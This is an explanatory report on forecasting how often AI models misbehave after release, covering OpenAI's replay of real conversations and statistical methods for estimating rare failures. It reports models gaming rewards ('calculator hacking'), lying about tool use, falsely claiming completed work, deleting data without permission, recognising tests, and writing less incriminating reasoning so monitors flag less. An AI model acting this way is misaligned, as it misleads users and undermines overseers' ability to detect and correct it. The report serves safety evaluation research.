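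Because the messages are a random sample, the share of bad replies is an estimate of how often users will get one. Most safety tests can't provide this, because their designers choose prompts likely to cause trouble. But the sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting failures in those excluded cases, such as when a lawyer uploads a contract.

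The new model also has to continue from replies it might not have written. Suppose the old model refused a request and the user rephrased it. The new model might have complied the first time, but the simulation tests only its response to the rephrased request. Williams and colleagues say simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures.

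### A failure that nobody had listed

GPT-5.1 had a new failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 continue conversations from the time of GPT-5 and ran the automated audit on its replies. They report that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. The users' ordinary questions were enough to bring out the failure in the new model, so the old conversations didn't need to contain it.

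This is encouraging but limited evidence, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Calculator hacking was fairly common, it is the only new failure they know of in this period, and OpenAI already knew about it at the time of the audit. An audit that found a failure nobody knew about would be more convincing.

For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that any new kind probably occurred at a rate below about 2.9 per 100,000. A failure at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the audit finds every new failure that occurs at least ten times, and finding calculator hacking once doesn't establish that.

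### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, and compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to assume that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The other was to use Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on Challenging Prompts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The set covers only nine of the 20 categories.

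Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 combined, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases within the categories that Challenging Prompts covers. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

Much of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 forecasts right and Challenging Prompts gets 7. The simulation's correct forecasts for extremism also depended on very few replies. Its rate was 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.2, which in a sample of around 200,000 is probably the difference between two flagged replies and one.

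Predicting the actual rates is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
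| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Its worst miss was calculator hacking, which it predicted would nearly disappear. Calculator hacking instead became about three times as common, and its rate was 21 times the forecast.

Before they saw the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered how they would score the forecasts. If the forecast rate is *p* and the judge flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

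−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

A lower score means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall improvement. Common behaviours carry the most weight in the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit.

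Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and observed rates (on a logarithmic scale) over the three releases. Almost any reasonable forecast will correlate well, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is just under 0.9, and a forecast that assumes nothing changed correlates about as well.

They emphasise the categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of these 11 categories, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did, compared with only 3 of the 9 other categories. Developers care most about large changes, but selecting these categories puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, since it must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. A developer also can't make this selection before a release, because she doesn't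 yet know which rates will change. She needs to know how often forecasts of a large increase come true, which the 8 of 11 result doesn't measure.

### How blind the forecasts were

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the main forecasts were blind, but they used software that the team had changed since the release.

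After looking at the outcomes, the team found two errors in its analysis. One had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. The other was a wrong figure for how often GPT-5.2 fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7), which had also favoured the simulation. The results changed at each stage:

| Stage | Simulation better than unchanged rates | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts |
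|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 categories (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts after the update | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the errors | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues say that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, even though p is below 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made before the release didn't clearly beat either alternative. Their openness about this makes the study more credible, and the registration lets readers see how much the result depended on later changes.

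### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by adding a simulation that is possible only after release. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. If the environment were perfect, this would reproduce the observed rate, apart from sampling noise. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

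forecast / observed = (forecast / simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic / observed)

The first ratio measures the effect of the change in traffic, and the second measures the effect of the environment. Suppose the observed rate is 30 per 100,000, the simulation on new traffic gives 10, and the forecast was 15. The environment made the estimate too low by a factor of 3, and the older traffic made it too high by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.

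For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so for calculator hacking, the environment must have been off by a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

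OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats this as good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right for these releases, but they were all similar models in the same product. If OpenAI gave a new model a tool that changed what people used it for, the change in traffic could easily become the larger problem.

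In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The opposite was true for the categories with the largest changes. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones would probably have been better.

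### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a full conversation or agent run and classified it as real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's private reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Third, they measured metagaming, which is reasoning about how the developer will grade or monitor the model.

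| Source | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
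| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each traditional test as tests. It usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

The simulated conversations predictably look real, since everything except the last reply is real. The result is still useful because it shows that the simulation adds no clues that this detector picks up. But the comparison exaggerates the practical advantage. Nobody designed AIME or SWE-bench to look like ordinary conversations, and the comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts, the main alternative in the forecasting study. OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional tests also come from real conversations and don't have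 this problem.

These results may not hold for newer models or for agents, whose environments are harder to imitate. According to the news site Transformer, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra frequently considered whether its test environment was simulated.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

To replay the last reply in a chat, a developer often needs only the text before it. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and each result can depend on files, servers and other people's work. Restoring all of these exactly, as in the replays of failed runs above, is often impossible at this scale. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

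Williams and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn in the simulation. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for an identical call, including errors such as a service that was temporarily down
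- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where it could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged realism. It saw the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the benefits added up.

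A simulated ending can look real and still be wrong. If the agent asks whether a backup exists and the simulator wrongly answers yes, the agent will base its next decision on a false fact. The original session helps least when the new model does something the old one didn't, which is also when new failures are most likely to occur.

A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehavior. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the original sessions. OpenAI describes the rates as just about within the error bars. This is good evidence that the simulator works for GPT-5.4, but it doesn't show that a newer model that behaves differently would get equally realistic responses.

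### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators, who have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats.

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

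Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For the categories involving dishonesty and similar problems, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the judge could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a separate analysis with five models and 19 categories, so its figures differ from those above. The average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.6 with access to the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Over all categories, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to notice that a rate has doubled.

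For the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors in estimates from WildChat were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is probably because WildChat contains hardly any conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Calculator hacking is also one of the six categories, but GPT-5.1 did it in replayed WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one. So WildChat can sometimes reveal a tool-related failure, but it isn't reliable for estimating how common such failures are.

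WildChat also lets anyone compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 prompts. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the two rankings of the 11 were almost identical.

It is unclear what this agreement means. Petri looks for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, which ordinary chats rarely bring out. Perhaps a model's behaviour in ordinary chats predicts its behaviour in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as hallucination. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking, but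 it might share that bias.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but has had trouble checking them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated, for example, that 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. It also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations to protect users' privacy had led the judge to wrongly report fabricated facts.

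By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so the fifth step of the method failed for that release. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement. OpenAI says that checking its forecasts will be a priority for future cards.

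OpenAI predicted how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5 by comparing simulations of both models, rather than comparing the new model's simulation with the old model's real rates. If the simulations miss two-thirds of some behaviour in both models, the forecast rates will be too low, but the ratio between them will be right. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and that harmful mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty.

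Some of these changes may be noise. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and didn't correct for the number of categories. With about 20 categories, up to two would pass this test even if nothing had changed.

Simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic gave estimates that were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures include only the error from the simulated environment, whereas a real forecast also has error from changes in traffic.

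OpenAI found some confirmation of its forecasts for coding agents used inside the company. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. OpenAI doesn't give the two sets of figures side by side, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol, so this wasn't purely a forecast from the previous model's traffic. The simulated endings were judged real only 42% of the time, compared with 47.5% in the GPT-5.5 card, but the judge was a newer model, so the simulator didn't necessarily get worse.

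In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This may well reflect a real improvement, but OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI detected misbehaviour in coding sessions by having a model judge the reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, there could be fewer flags partly because misbehaviour has become harder to detect.

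### What an accurate forecast can miss

The forecasts and the later checks use the same judge, so a systematic mistake by the judge can appear in both and leave the forecast looking accurate. This matters more for rare behaviours than for the jailbreaks discussed earlier. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds about 10 false cases per 100,000, which is roughly the entire measured rate for several of the 20 categories. OpenAI says it had validated the judges for its system cards, but that their labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. People could check the labels by reading a random sample of the flagged replies, and a sample of unflagged ones to look for misses.

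OpenAI also trains the model, holds the conversations, supplies the judge and reports how well the forecasts did. Registering the forecasts makes it harder to adjust them later, but outsiders still can't recalculate the observed rates. An auditor with confidential access to the conversations could recalculate them without publishing the conversations. The auditor could also use another company's judge to see whether the results depend on OpenAI's.

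Old conversations can't represent uses that don't exist yet. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, days before agents based on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The simulation had replayed employees' coding sessions, which presumably contained nothing like a benchmark with impossible tasks and hundreds of agents on a shared message board, so even a perfect forecast for those sessions could have failed to predict the attack.

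Replaying conversations can miss rare failures even when the traffic stays the same. OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures in that time. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate afterwards. They still recommend separate tests for the most serious risks.

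## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times without seeing a failure. To find out how high the failure rate could still be, she can look for the rate at which such a clean test would become unlikely. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. She sets this to 5% and solves for *p*:

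(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. At any failure rate above 3/n, fewer than about 5% of tests would come out clean, so a clean test puts the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 59 clean runs that the coding agent's engineer needed to rule out a 5% failure rate follow the same rule.)

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

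The rule needs so many trials because each one shows only whether the model failed. If a model fails in one out of 1,000 answers to one query and never fails on another, a single answer to each will almost always show no failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences in failure rate to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

### From failures to probabilities of failure

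Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. They use it to define three measures of risk for a set of *n* queries:

- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the queries
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold
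- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Two hypothetical models show how much these can differ over 100,000 queries. Model A has a 20% chance of failing on each of ten queries and never fails on the rest. Model B has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing on each query.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 20% | 0.005% |
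| Behaviour frequency (threshold of 10%) | 0.01% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 89% | 99% |

Model B is almost certain to fail somewhere, although no single query is especially dangerous. Its developer can't fix this by finding and blocking a few bad queries, though that might work for model A.

### Extending the line

To forecast these risks, the evaluator estimates the elicitation probability of every query in a small test and gives each query the score

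ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. She then looks at the share of queries *S* that score above a given level. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score, 2 in 1,000 at the second highest, and so on. She fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

ln S = aψ + b

and extends it to scores that no query in the test reached. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.

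The line is expected to be straight because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the line approximately straight at high scores. They support this assumption partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and partly by showing that it often fits their data.

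To forecast the score Q that one query in *n* will exceed, she sets *S* to 1/n:

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print the second formula with −b instead of +b, which doesn't follow from the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with the plus sign.

The formula has a simple consequence. Since −ln p equals e^(−ψ), every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third at each step:

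| Position of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

With the sign as printed, the last forecast would be 99.6%. The sign is probably just a misprint, since the real forecasts could hardly have been accurate with an error that large.

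The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. If the line held for all the queries that matter, and the model answered 100,000 of them once each, the aggregate risk would be about 12%.

An ordinary test of the 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would show no failures more than 99.8% of the time. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 uses, while the forecast expects about 0.13. The forecast is over 2,000 times as precise, but only if the line stays straight well beyond the data. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the top 1 in 1,000 had a probability of two in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%.

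### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely models were to give harmful answers to questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries per topic, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

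Across all settings, the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, this rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. That is the safer direction in which to be biased, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

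| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors probably mattered little in practice, because "failure" in this experiment meant producing one exact sentence, which is usually extremely unlikely, and the forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

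A single pass through the model gives the probability of an exact sentence. But a harmful answer can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a keyword showing useful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the change 75% of the time.

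These are good results, but the second experiment covered only failures that were already fairly common for some queries. With 500 answers, the lowest nonzero elicitation probability an evaluator can measure is 0.2%, so she couldn't have used this method in the worked example, where the worst query fails once in 10,000 answers.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to predict which of two models would write more effective attacks for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

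### Power-seeking in multiple-choice questions

The line can also forecast failures that nobody is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, about power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts to copy itself elsewhere. In one power-seeking question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies that reshape how the agency governs. The system prompt varies, so the forecast is of how badly the model will behave under the worst of many system prompts.

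Across the three kinds of question, the forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the forecasts were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push it above 50% were off by a factor of about 11, compared with over 12,000 for the log-normal method.

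But the two methods did about equally well for averages and similar summaries over ten questions. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model that picks the power-seeking option in a questionnaire may not seek power when it has real tools.

### Queries unlike those in the test

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets came from the same generated pool. Real users may ask about things that no test query covers.

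Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

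This result is very different from the original study's, in which 34% of forecasts were underestimates. The most likely explanation is that Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each topic from a single instruction, so the queries resembled one another, while real toxic prompts are a mixture of many kinds. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, but a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If that kind is also unusually dangerous, the ten highest test scores won't reflect the danger. Drawing the test queries at random from real traffic doesn't solve this problem, because the sample is still too small.

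The line may also bend. The forecast will be too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line would imply, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Even if the line were perfectly straight, the forecast would have some error because ten scores from a random sample are noisy. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the standard way of estimating *S* for each of the ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

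In a game where models had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately mismatched the test and deployment prompts. They drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds. This more than quadrupled the forecast's average squared error.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and train the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual result. With a small Qwen model in the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

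A model could learn to look predictable on the measured score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the leak came after the first token, and in none after training. That is reassuring for this game, but they haven't tested the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

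### Users who try again

The forecast assumes that users draw their queries at random, but a user who gets a refusal can reword the request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. They estimated each version's probability of getting a harmful answer, using a technique explained below. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

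Users also share queries that work. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1.7%. If someone posts that query online and 200 people try it once each, there is about a 97% chance that at least one gets the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt, so their forecasts are better suited to accidents in ordinary use than to determined misuse.

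As with OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, a judge's occasional false alarms can also make up most of a very small measured probability.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

An evaluator who wants to measure a small elicitation probability directly can use importance sampling. She creates a modified model that fails much more often, samples answers from it, and gives each answer a weight to correct for the modification. If *p(x)* is the probability that the original model gives the answer *x*, and *q(x)* is the probability that the modified model gives it, the estimate from *k* answers is

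estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where *h* is 1 if the judge counts the answer as a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the modified model fails 20% of the time, with each failure 2,000 times as likely as before. Out of 500 answers from the modified model, about 100 will be failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

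Angell and colleagues create the modified model by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes. They find these numbers by comparing the model's average activity on harmful and harmless examples. They then bring the modified model closer to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search picks the combination that should give the least noisy estimates.

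The tests covered five open models and 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in response to harmless questions, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the modified model misses one of the ways the original can fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the modification makes only the first kind more common. With 500 samples, the evaluator will usually see many failures of the first kind and none of the second. Her estimate will then be about half the true value, and repeating the test will usually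 give about the same wrong answer. About 2.5% of the time, a failure of the second kind will appear with a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about 20 times the true value. Over many tests the estimates average out to the true value, although hardly any of them is close to it.

The evaluator can also apply the method to queries instead of answers, by choosing queries likely to cause a failure and correcting for how rare they are. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models that always picked the most likely token. They estimated how often random text would lead to a particular next token, choosing tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal activity, limiting each method to about 65,000 runs of the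 model, while finding the true values took over 4 billion. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs, this kind of importance sampling often finds no query that triggers the output and so returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. They argue that the choice of method should depend on how serious each kind of error is. In their tests, a method that tended to overestimate came out ahead when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, and their own less biased method usually did when the scoring treated both errors about equally.

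Extrapolation has one clear advantage over importance sampling: it doesn't require testers to deliberately cause many severe failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum point out can be dangerous even in a test. This danger matters little when the failure is a chatbot's offensive reply, but a lot when the system is an agent with internet access.

The two approaches can also be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the small probabilities needed for the line. Angell and colleagues tried a related combination. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random and used the estimates for 30% of them to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, with 25 rewordings of each request, both groups must have contained versions of the same requests.

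### Tests on 2026 models

None of these experiments used a leading model from 2026. Outsiders usually can't use importance sampling on answers with such models, because creating the modified version requires the model's weights. Angell and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations and models that reason before answering.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did test two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a third approach that needs only prompts and responses. They estimated how often a random prompt produces an extremely long answer, which wastes computing resources. Their method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

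1. It generates 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers.
2. It makes random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the length of the shortest one kept, until it has 1,000 prompts again.
3. It repeats this until enough answers reach the target length.

Each round of selection keeps the top 10%, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This method used 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one that reached the target, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

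Neither figure measures how often users will see this behaviour. The method uses a small model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, and switching to a different small model changed some estimates for other models by up to a factor of 100. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude is also doubtful, because Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four set-ups and found good agreement, but they say they haven't validated it for much rarer events.

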